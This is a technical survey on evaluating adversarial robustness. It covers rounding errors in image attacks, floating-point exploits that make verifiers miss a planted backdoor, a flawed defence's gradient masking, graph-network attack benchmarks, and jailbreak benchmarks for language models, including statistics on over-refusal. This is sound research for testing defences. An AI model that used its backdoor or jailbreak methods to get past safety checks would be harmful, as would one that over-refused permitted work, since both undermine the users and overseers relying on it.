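Attacks usually work with fractional pixel values, but a standard image file, with 8 bits per colour channel, stores only whole numbers. An adversarial image may therefore stop fooling the network once it has been saved and reloaded. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examines this problem in 35 attack methods and 20 open-source tools.

Rounding affects small perturbations most. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each value by 0.33 grey levels, so rounding to the nearest level removes it. An even change of 0.6 levels rounds up to 1, which increases the ℓ2 length from 0.91 to 1.52. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding removes some changes and enlarges others.

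In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding rarely affects the success of FGSM at an ε of 0.1, about 25 grey levels, but that they could not ignore it for their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. They counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) compares attacks with and without rounding and similarly finds that large perturbations are almost unaffected, while attacks that stop just past the decision boundary can fail when rounding pushes the image back.

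The direction of rounding matters too. Suppose a pixel starts at level 120. Dropping the fraction turns 127.9 into 127 and 112.1 into 112, so an increase of 7.9 becomes 7 but a decrease of 7.9 becomes 8. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the loss gradient to choose which way to round, so that more attacks still succeed after rounding.

Rounding to the nearest 8-bit level cannot push an image past an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, because the original pixels and the limit are both whole numbers of levels. It can push an image past an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, since a change of 7.905 levels becomes 8, or past an ℓ2 limit. If the threat model requires image files, the tester should save each image in a lossless format, reload it, measure its distance from the original, and run the network on it again.

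### Resizing and normalisation

Code that loads or prepares an image can also alter the perturbation. For example, if an attack adds a checkerboard of +8 and −8 grey levels, halving the image's width and height by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels removes the perturbation completely.

Other resizing methods can enlarge a perturbation. One common form of bicubic interpolation computes the value halfway between two pixels as a weighted sum of the four nearest pixels in a line, with weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If the attack changes those pixels by −8, +8, +8 and −8 levels, the new value rises by 10 levels.

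Libraries can give different results for the same method. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) reports that when shrinking an image with anti-aliasing, Pillow, PyTorch and JAX widen the interpolation kernel, whereas scikit-image blurs the image first. The choice affected a classifier's results, although the paper cautions that this does not show that classifiers are exceptionally fragile. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) also finds sizeable differences between libraries and warns that they can destabilise a model's robustness.

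Switching to a different image-decoding program after training can also lower accuracy, according to *SysNoise* (2023). *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) calls such problems "silent errors" because the evaluation runs normally but some predictions are wrong. In its tests on one ImageNet network, the top five predictions depended on the resizing method, and the order of data-type conversion and normalisation also made a difference.

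A mismatch in normalisation changes the perturbation budget directly. If the model's code divides pixel values by 0.25 but the code that converts adversarial images back multiplies by 0.20, a perturbation of 8 grey levels becomes 6.4.

The simplest protocol is to resize and crop the image before attacking it, then save the adversarial image at that size so that nothing resizes it again. If the attacker has to supply a full-size photograph, the attack must include the resizing step, and the tester should measure the perturbation at full size.

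### What a certificate proves

A certificate has to cover every image within the budget. Suppose the true class's lead over its rival is 2a − b, where a and b are two pixel values. If the budget lets a vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3, the lead is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so no adversarial example exists within the budget.

A verifier is a program that produces such proofs. Many verifiers pass ranges like these through a network layer by layer. The ranges tend to become too wide, so an incomplete verifier may be unable to decide whether an image is robust. A complete verifier can in principle always decide, but may take too long.

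Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that one recent CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to certify has an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.34% of the images.

Most of these proofs assume the network computes without rounding error, and the verifier may introduce rounding errors of its own. Even if the verifier's result is correct for exact arithmetic, the network that actually runs may give a different label when its top two scores are nearly equal.

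### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard exploited this difference in MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then searched for adversarial examples in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an image within the budget on which the true class's lead is almost as small as possible.
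3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image. Keep the changes that reduce the lead, and continue until the label flips or the search reaches its limit.

The attack found adversarial examples in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the same convolutions. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method, but in only 8 of 64 with matrix multiplication on the same GPU.

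Jia and Rinard darkened each image to put it at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so these results do not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds acted as a safety margin, although Jia and Rinard could still fool it with a specially built network.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed a network to cause errors. It made MIPVerify miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. One unit in the network computes 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1. The network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. But 64-bit floating-point numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so a solver that adds the 1 earlier rounds it away and gets 0.

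This unit acted as a switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network changed its answer to the next digit. The perturbation budget was 0.1, so an attacker could brighten that pixel enough to trigger the backdoor in any image. MIPVerify found adversarial examples for only 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network, even though they existed for all of them.

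To defend against this particular attack, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two large weights then no longer cancel, which disables the switch about half the time. In a case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. The network's ordinary accuracy stayed at 98.11%.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images on networks in which they had not built a backdoor. Their method moves an image towards the decision boundary by the certified distance, then tries neighbouring floating-point values. They measured the distance first with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may round it down, and then more strictly, with an upper limit on the true distance. A valid certificate should reduce the attack's success rate to zero under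 both measures.

| Target | Success rate, ordinary distance | Success rate, strict distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers trained on MNIST | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| MNIST network with one hidden unit, certified by β-CROWN | 2.6% | Not tested |
| MNIST network with 100 hidden units, certified by an optimisation solver | 15.83% | Not tested |

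The rates are much lower under the strict measure, so many of the successes on linear classifiers depended on rounding in the distance. The network results come from an unusually demanding test, in which Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial image, then used the verifier to try to certify a radius equal to that image's distance. A benchmark with a fixed budget would rarely test a point so close to the decision boundary.

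### Outward rounding and sound verifiers

Subtracting a small constant from every certified radius does not reliably correct for rounding error, because the error depends on the model and the input, so no single constant works for every model. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear example in which the error reached about 1,000, though its inputs were in the billions, far outside the range of image pixels.

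Outward rounding calculates a suitable margin as the program runs. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, and after every operation it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. In the two-pixel example, the minimum lead of 0.5 might become 0.4999999, which is still enough for a proof. When Jin and colleagues computed the certificates for random linear classifiers this way, their attack's success rate fell to 0% under both measures of distance.

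Some verifiers apply the same principle to the network's own rounding errors, an approach called sound floating-point analysis. Jia and Rinard point out that the resulting proof depends on how the network runs, so switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware can invalidate it. They ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

A solver could use exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. This would remove its rounding errors, but it would probably be slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also ran with exact arithmetic. Another option is a quantised network, which restricts weights and internal values to a coarse grid. If the grid is coarse enough, the program can remove small errors completely by rounding to the nearest grid value.

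### Correcting randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs a different repair. This method classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If at least a share p of all noisy copies would get that label, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.994, the radius is about 1.26.

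Rounding undermines the randomized smoothing proof mainly when noise is added to the image, since the proof works for almost any classifier, including one that rounds internally. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-pixel classifier that checks whether (x − a) + a equals x on the computer, with a = 210/255. Adding noise to a rounds the result in a way that this check can detect. The check succeeds for essentially all noisy copies of a, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The method certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, yet the smoothed classifier's label changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

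Voráček and Hein extended the idea to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two groups. Their classifier had 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

The correction rounds every noisy pixel to a whole grey level before it reaches the network. To avoid errors in generating and adding the noise, the program draws these whole-number values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision. For the one-pixel classifier, the certified radius falls to 0.6, so the certified range no longer includes 0.

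The correction has little effect on certified accuracy for ordinary image classifiers. In Voráček and Hein's main comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Certification time rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per image when the program reused the same noise for every image, and to 31.70 seconds when it generated fresh noise.

### Testing the verifiers

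VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, changed its rules in 2026 to deal with rounding. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, which are inputs that disprove the claimed property. As a result, one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it that was slightly outside the permitted inputs.

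According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers now allow no tolerance on the input. They run each counterexample through a fixed version of the same software on a CPU. If the output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets full points, but they do not use that counterexample to penalise another verifier's proof. The organisers acknowledge that this makes the decision reproducible but still dependent on the software.

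The 2026 results list one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems in the main track. They list 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. These figures do not measure how often rounding causes errors. Agate's developer, for example, attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.

A false proof can also go unnoticed, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by hiding 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, much as Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial examples to test attacks. It exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The 2026 competition included problems based on this work, along with 100 others whose answers the organisers knew.

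Developers can also limit their claims of floating-point soundness to certain hardware. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness on a CPU, but they entered it in the competition, where it came third, on a machine with a GPU. Its competition results may therefore not all have that guarantee.

### Ordinary benchmarks and claimed guarantees

Rounding inside the network rarely matters for an ordinary robust accuracy figure. Jia and Rinard's random search always succeeded when the true class's lead was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. If the leads left after an attack were spread evenly between 0 and 1, fewer than one image in a million would be that close to the boundary, so a test on 10,000 images would probably contain none. The network might also label such an image differently between runs on a GPU. Mistakes in the budget, file format or resizing can affect many images, so testers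 should check for those first.

A single false certificate among 10,000 images would change certified accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but the guarantee for that image would be invalid. The risk is greater when the network's supplier benefits from passing the test, because Zombori et al. and Voráček and Hein showed how to create large errors deliberately. A buyer who relies on a certificate should ask for a proof that covers the number format, software and hardware in use, and have the network verified again if any of these changes.

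## Adapting benchmark code to a new study

Benchmark code that works on its original models can give wrong results when a researcher adapts it to another network, dataset or defence. DEEPSEC had this problem when it rewrote published attacks for its own interface, but changing one line can distort results just as much. Most of these mistakes make a network look more robust than it is, and few cause an error message.

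### Common mistakes and quick tests

| Mistake | Usual effect on measured robustness | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pixel range | Higher or lower | Print the smallest and largest pixel values and the largest change |
| Normalising twice | Lower | Compare accuracy on unaltered images with the published figure |
| Attacking images after normalisation | Higher or lower | Convert the largest change back to grey levels |
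| Leaving the network in training mode | Usually higher | Classify the same batch twice, and compare the network before and after the attack |
| Layers that depend on the batch | Higher or lower | Classify one image alone and in two different batches |
| Passing probabilities instead of logits | Higher | Add up the outputs for each image and see whether they always sum to 1 |
| Detaching part of the gradient | Higher | Move a short way along the gradient and compare the predicted and actual change in loss |
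| Random or non-differentiable preprocessing | Higher | Classify one image 20 times, and look at the gradient through the preprocessing alone |
| Wrong label numbers | Lower | Check accuracy on unaltered images class by class |
| Default settings from a fork (a modified copy of the code) | Usually higher | Print every setting when the run starts |

Measuring accuracy on unaltered images takes one pass through the data and reveals several of these mistakes. It cannot reveal a fault that affects only the gradient, because such a fault leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

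A wrong pixel range can make measured robust accuracy too low or too high. AutoAttack clips every pixel to between 0 and 1. If a new dataset stores pixels from 0 to 255, clipping leaves an almost black image, which the network probably misclassifies, and the benchmark counts this as a successful attack. The largest pixel change in the log is then up to 254 instead of about 0.031. If someone removes the clipping but keeps ε at 8/255, the attack can change each pixel by only 0.03 of a grey level, and robust accuracy hardly drops.

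Training mode changes how some layers work. Dropout switches off random units, which makes the outputs noisy. Batch normalisation rescales each image using statistics from the whole batch, so an image's predicted label can depend on the other images in the batch. In PyTorch, it also updates its stored averages on every forward pass, so a long attack gradually alters the network under test. One of the flawed evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues repaired had left such a layer in training mode.

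If a network already ends in a softmax, a cross-entropy attack applies a second one. When a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 1 and the others 0, the second softmax turns that 1 into 0.23, so the loss is 1.46, its lowest possible value. A loss that stays above 1.46 on images the network classifies confidently is therefore a good sign of this mistake. The DLR loss normally avoids underflow, but here its gradient has to pass back through the network's own softmax, where it can vanish.

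PyTorch normally stops with an error if the new code cuts the gradient path to the pixels completely, but a partial cut is easier to miss. For example, if a defence averages the outputs of two networks and the adapted code detaches one output, the attack uses gradients from the other network only and fails more often than it should.

Random preprocessing requires a different version of AutoAttack, which averages 20 gradients at each step. This version uses only APGD, with the cross-entropy and untargeted DLR losses, so its results are not directly comparable with those from the standard version.

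If labels are numbered from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9, ordinary accuracy falls close to zero, which is hard to overlook. Missing labels are harder to notice. If the user calls APGD directly without labels, AutoAttack's code uses the network's own predictions instead. Every image then counts as correct at the start, so initial accuracy appears to be 100%.

A fork may also run different attacks under the same name. Croce and Hein switched AutoAttack to the targeted versions of DLR and FAB in August 2020, so earlier copies run the untargeted ones. In later code, the "standard" settings also depend on the norm. For ℓ1, cross-entropy APGD uses five restarts instead of one, and targeted APGD targets five wrong classes instead of nine.

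### Tasks with few classes

The untargeted DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted form in standard AutoAttack needs four. For a chosen wrong class t, the targeted loss is

$$\text{targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Croce and Hein changed the denominator to keep the loss from becoming constant. Suppose the logits are 5, 2, 1 and 0, the true class has logit 5, and the target class has logit 1. With the untargeted denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, the loss would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1. It would stay at −1 for any logits in the same order, so its gradient would be zero. Their denominator also includes the fourth logit, so the loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and varies with the logits.

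| Number of classes | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | What to change in standard AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible | Impossible | Replace the DLR attack and give FAB one target class |
| 3 | Works | Impossible | Replace the targeted DLR attack and give FAB two target classes |
| 4 to 9 | Works | Works | Lower the number of target classes from nine to one less than the number of classes |
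| 10 | Works | Works | Nothing |
| More than 10 | Works | Works | Nothing, but the targeted attacks try only nine wrong classes |

Early AutoAttack code crashed on two-class tasks with an index error whose message contained nothing about the number of classes. Later code counts the classes before the attack starts.

A programmer who gets the index error might replace the third-largest logit with the second-largest, which is worse than the crash. With two classes, the loss becomes −1 whenever the network is right and +1 whenever it is wrong, so the gradient is zero, the attack does nothing, and robust accuracy equals the accuracy on the starting images.

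For a two-class task, a tester can combine cross-entropy APGD, APGD with a plain logit difference (as Mahmood and colleagues used on ballots), FAB and Square Attack. The tester loses nothing by dropping the separate targeted attacks, because there is only one wrong class. AutoAttack's "custom" mode accepts a list of chosen attacks, but the logit difference requires new code. The report should list the attacks instead of calling the result an AutoAttack score.

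AutoAttack's check that warns of zero gradients runs only in its DLR attacks, and only at the starting point. A two-class test that drops DLR therefore loses the check, even though some of the two-class ballot networks had the zero gradients it is meant to detect. The tester has to add the check to the cross-entropy attack.

With three classes, untargeted DLR still runs, but it is a weak substitute for the targeted attack. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes AutoAttack's untargeted variants as fast but less effective. It proposes an untargeted variant that takes little compute, starts with cross-entropy and is almost as effective as targeted APGD. For three classes, it is simpler to maximise z_t − z_y for each of the two wrong classes t in turn.

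Some two-class networks have a single output s and turn it into a probability with a sigmoid. Attack code written for one logit per class will treat such a network as having only one class, so the softmax is always 1. Replacing s with the pair of logits (0, s) gives the same probabilities and lets the attack code work.

The targeted APGD in TorchAttacks assumes ten classes by default and targets nine wrong ones. On a five-class task, it crashes when it reaches the fifth target, but only if some image is still classified correctly after the first four. The same code may therefore finish normally in a trial on an undefended network but crash on a robust one.

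### Sabre and the wrong gradient

Diallo and Patras presented the defence Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Sabre cleans each image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they reported that the best attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the strongest earlier defence.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line of the evaluation code to remove the BPDA wrapper around the cleaning step. BPDA computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged, but the step was already differentiable, so BPDA replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Without the wrapper, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On MNIST, at an ε of 0.3, it fell below 5%, and then to 0% when Carlini raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100.

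The published results already contained warning signs. Sabre was 92.66% accurate at an ε of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn any image grey. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 images of the paper and the 2019 checklist for testing defences, and GPT-4 identified both problems when he directed it to the relevant passages.

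According to Carlini, Sabre's authors accepted that the correction reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. They then released three more versions of the code:

| Release | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change to the attack | CIFAR-10 before the change | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a useful gradient | Removed BPDA | 11% attack success | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient with the wrong sign | Added BPDA | Not reported | 0% |
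| Third | A different rounding step had a zero gradient | Skipped the rounding during the attack only | About 90% robust accuracy | 0% |
| Fourth | Unknown | Reversed the sign of the step size | 100% accuracy under PGD | 4% |

The rounding function in the second release was meant to be differentiable, but between its jumps it had a small, constant negative slope. Under an ℓ∞ budget, even a tiny negative slope reverses every PGD step. Carlini calls this the most extreme gradient masking he has seen.

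On MNIST, the second release rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, and the attack succeeded on only 21% of images. The success rate was low because of the rounding: most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot move them past the halfway point. Earlier work had reported an attack success rate of 13% with this kind of rounding alone. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded every time.

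Two of the CIFAR-10 results come with reservations. Carlini had to train the network for the second release himself, using the authors' code, because they had not provided a trained one. For the fourth, the authors did not check the list of adversarial examples he sent them. But these reservations do little to support the original claim, which already failed to hold after the first and simplest correction.

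It is also unclear which code produced the published figures. The authors first told Carlini that they had accidentally left the rounding out of the original release. They later removed the rounding and said that the version without it matched their experiments. Carlini points out that the two statements cannot both be true. He also found that the fourth release scored 100% under the supplied PGD attack, while the paper reported 93%.

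The authors replied to an advance copy of Carlini's criticisms of the evaluation. They said they had used BPDA only to ensure differentiability, whatever the details of the implementation. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to stronger filtering of noisier inputs. They agreed with the theory about ε = 0.5 but said it did not guarantee that any particular attack would find the perturbations. This is true, but in saying so they conceded that the attack had failed to find adversarial examples that must exist.

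They also explained that by "adaptive attack" they meant choosing the most successful of several existing attacks for each image. They left attacks designed against Sabre itself for future work and considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini objects that an attacker who can compute gradients can always ignore them.

Using BPDA concealed the weakness in the first release but revealed it in the second. When a defence includes preprocessing, a tester should therefore attack it once with the true gradient and once with a substitute, and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail.

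### Tuning and data splits in graph networks

Changing the model type brings choices that image benchmarks rarely involve. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's features and links. An attacker typically adds or removes links, and the budget Δ is the number of changes. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, whereas a poisoning attack changes it beforehand, so the network trains on the altered graph.

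Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, argue that earlier papers tested their attacks under conditions too different to compare. Nettack's designers tested their well-known 2018 attack on one type of network with fixed settings. PR-BCD's designers did not compare their attack with Nettack, even on small graphs. Ngo and colleagues also criticise the tests of GOttack, which four of them had designed, because those tests used fixed settings and did not vary the data split (the division of the nodes into training, validation and test sets).

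The new comparison used the same five random splits of each graph for every attack. Both the target networks and the substitute networks used to compute the attacks were tuned on unaltered validation data, and each test was repeated three times per split. The whole study took 453,461 training runs.

The order of the attacks differed between homophilic graphs, where linked nodes usually belong to the same class, and heterophilic graphs, where they often do not.

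| Attack | Average rank, homophilic graphs | Average rank, heterophilic graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L¹D-RND | 6.27 | 2.33 |

These ranks compare seven attacks on undefended networks, where 1 is the strongest. L¹D-RND is a deliberately naive baseline that picks links using node degree (the number of links a node has) and features, without gradients.

Tuning the target network alone changed the success rate of one poisoning attack, SGA, against one type of network by an average of 15.27% across budgets. Tuned networks were generally more vulnerable on two of the citation graphs but sometimes more robust on a third, so a study that skips tuning can overestimate or underestimate robustness.

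The choice of target nodes also affects the results. Many papers follow Nettack's method of picking ten nodes that the network classifies confidently, ten that it only just gets right and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues chose 50, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest. Highly connected nodes were hard to attack even without a defence, with misclassification rates between 5% and 28%, so leaving them out makes attacks look more effective.

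These comparisons isolate the effects of tuning and target choice. The effect of the splits shows mainly in the variation between runs, which is large enough to cast doubt on some of the rankings. On one citation graph, with a single change allowed, six attacks had success rates between 26.3% and 32.1%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points if the 0.04 printed in the table is a fraction. On one heterophilic graph, the naive baseline averaged 24.9% with a standard deviation of 33.1 points, so a single split could have put it almost anywhere in the ranking.

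Moving a defence to another dataset produced a misleading score. GNNGuard, which removes suspicious links, was the best defence on the homophilic graphs. On Chameleon, a heterophilic graph of Wikipedia pages, it removed every link. All the attacks on links then had a success rate of exactly 0%, because the network no longer used any links. Counting the remaining links would reveal the problem.

The naive baseline attack did best in 26 of 30 tests against another defence, GRAND. The attacks were mostly computed on an undefended substitute and then transferred, so this result is less surprising than it would be in a white-box image benchmark, where it would suggest that the gradient-based attacks had failed. Ngo and colleagues chose this setting because they considered it more practical, and they left out attacks designed against each defence, so their figures for defended networks are not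 worst-case results.

The benchmark's released code, splits and settings are a better starting point for a new study than the paper's pseudocode. The pseudocode counts an attack as successful when the network's prediction is still correct, and it passes the test nodes to the training function during tuning. Both are probably mistakes in the write-up, but anyone who copied the pseudocode literally would report accuracy as attack success and let test data influence the choice of settings.

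### An order of work

The safest way to start is to reproduce a published entry unchanged. For image classifiers, RobustBench provides a function that takes a network, a dataset and a threat model, and returns accuracy before and after AutoAttack. Since Croce and colleagues rerun submitted models themselves, a large difference from the leaderboard probably comes from the new installation.

The tester should then make the changes that ought to have no effect, such as a new data loader, model wrapper or batch size, and repeat the test after each one. This invented log uses the same network and 200 images throughout:

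| Run | Change | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94% | 70% |
| 2 | New data loader | 94% | 70% |
| 3 | New model wrapper | 94% | 82% |
| 4 | Softmax removed from the wrapper | 94% | 70% |

The wrapper must have caused the rise in run 3, because nothing else changed. If the tester had also replaced the network, the extra 12 points would have looked like a better defence.

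Researchers can also change the attack library at this stage. The SecML-Torch tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* sets up the same ℓ∞ attack through its own code, Foolbox and AdvLib, with random starts turned off. Large differences between the three results would suggest a fault in the setup or in one of the libraries.

The tester should change the network, dataset or defence only after this, still one at a time. These changes are expected to affect the result, so there is no longer a published figure to match. An undefended network like the one in RobustBench's model zoo, trained on the new data, can serve as a control.

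Finally, the tester should turn the first run into a regression test, a short check that runs again after every change to the code. About 100 images are enough. The test should run the published network and the undefended control on the same images each time, with the same seeds and software versions. It should store the logits for the unaltered images, the list of images that each attack fooled, and the number of forward and backward passes. It should allow for small rounding differences in the logits and for a few borderline images on which an attack's success changes between runs.

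A regression test can be too lenient. The tester can check for this by reintroducing a known fault, such as the extra softmax or a detached gradient, in a copy of the code and confirming that the test fails.

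## Benchmarks of attacks on language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Jailbreak benchmarks have many of the same problems as image benchmarks, but somebody also has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and rounding errors can change the answer itself.

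### Success without a perturbation budget

Text has no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget ε, because people who use a chatbot can usually type whatever they like. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox of the same name for testing language models, instead measures the attacker's effort in queries to the model, running time and arithmetic operations. The toolbox counts the effort of finding a prompt separately from that of generating answers, since almost all the effort goes into finding the prompt in some attacks and into generating answers in others.

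Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate (ASR) for a harmful behaviour y as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, and f_T(xᵢ) is the model's T-token answer. The judge c, a person or a program, returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

Measured robust accuracy on images is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In language model benchmarks, however, a judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) can be too low or too high. It is a lower bound on the success rate of the strongest possible attack only if the judge is reliable.

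Benchmark results also depend on how many answers an attack may request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing this number can reverse the ranking of attacks, and that a model that refuses once may give an unsafe answer if asked again. If each random answer has a 2% chance of being harmful, 50 answers give a 64% chance of at least one harmful answer.

### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test setups in earlier work, with little overlap between the attacks compared. HarmBench replaces them with a single list of 510 behaviours, each describing something a model should not do. The list contains 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests with background text and 110 requests with an image. Researchers may use 100 behaviours for development but must not tune an attack or defence on the other 410.

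In a test, the attack turns each behaviour into prompts, the model answers them, and the judge labels the answers. The model generates 512 tokens with greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. Earlier papers had not standardised this length, although Mazeika and colleagues found that it could change the ASR by up to 30% with older judges that searched for set phrases. Such a judge would miss a refusal that came after the cut-off, for example.

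An answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tried to carry out the behaviour, even if it did so badly. A malicious program with a bug still counts, because the benchmark is meant to measure a model's safeguards rather than its skill. Copyright is an exception: the answer must contain the protected text itself, which the software detects by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the text).

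For everything else, the judge is a version of the language model Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. They also tested judges on three kinds of tricky answer: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and an answer to a different harmful request. Many judges from earlier papers did badly on these.

The first comparison covered 18 attacks and 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low ASR on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, so a single attack is as poor a test of language models as it is of image models.

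### JailbreakBench

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter list of 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. These pairs help detect excessive refusal, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests even without an added defence, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. The maintainers flag any new model or defence that refuses more than 90% of them.

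The project also stores attack texts, which it calls artifacts. Each record contains the prompt, the answer, the judge's verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries. Other researchers can rerun a stored prompt, or apply a new judge to a stored answer, without repeating the attack.

The public leaderboard uses RobustBench's code but takes a different approach. Chao and colleagues fix the system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the decoding method, the answer length and the judge. They leave the choice of attack open because they expect a good attack to vary with the defence.

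Chao and colleagues' own first tests of defences were weaker than this, because they replayed prompts that had worked on the undefended model, as DEEPSEC had done with images. GCG, a white-box attack that searches over tokens, succeeded on 80% of behaviours with undefended Vicuna, but its stored prompts succeeded on only 4% when the SmoothLLM defence was added. Chao and colleagues say that such replays give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate.

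The two benchmarks can give very different results for the same attack and model:

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 510 | 100 |
| Matching harmless requests | None | 100 |
| Answer length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Main judge | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task | Llama 3 70B, with written instructions |
| ASR of GCG on Llama 2 7B | 31.8% | 3% |

Chao and colleagues attribute their low figures for GCG mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. The shorter answers may also have contributed.

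### How much judges disagree

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts with their answers and added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak answers and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The majority label served as the correct answer for six automatic judges:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
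|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

HarmBench's judge had outperformed all the other judges on the validation answers that Mazeika and colleagues labelled. It did worse here largely because it flagged many of the 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. A judge's accuracy on one set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

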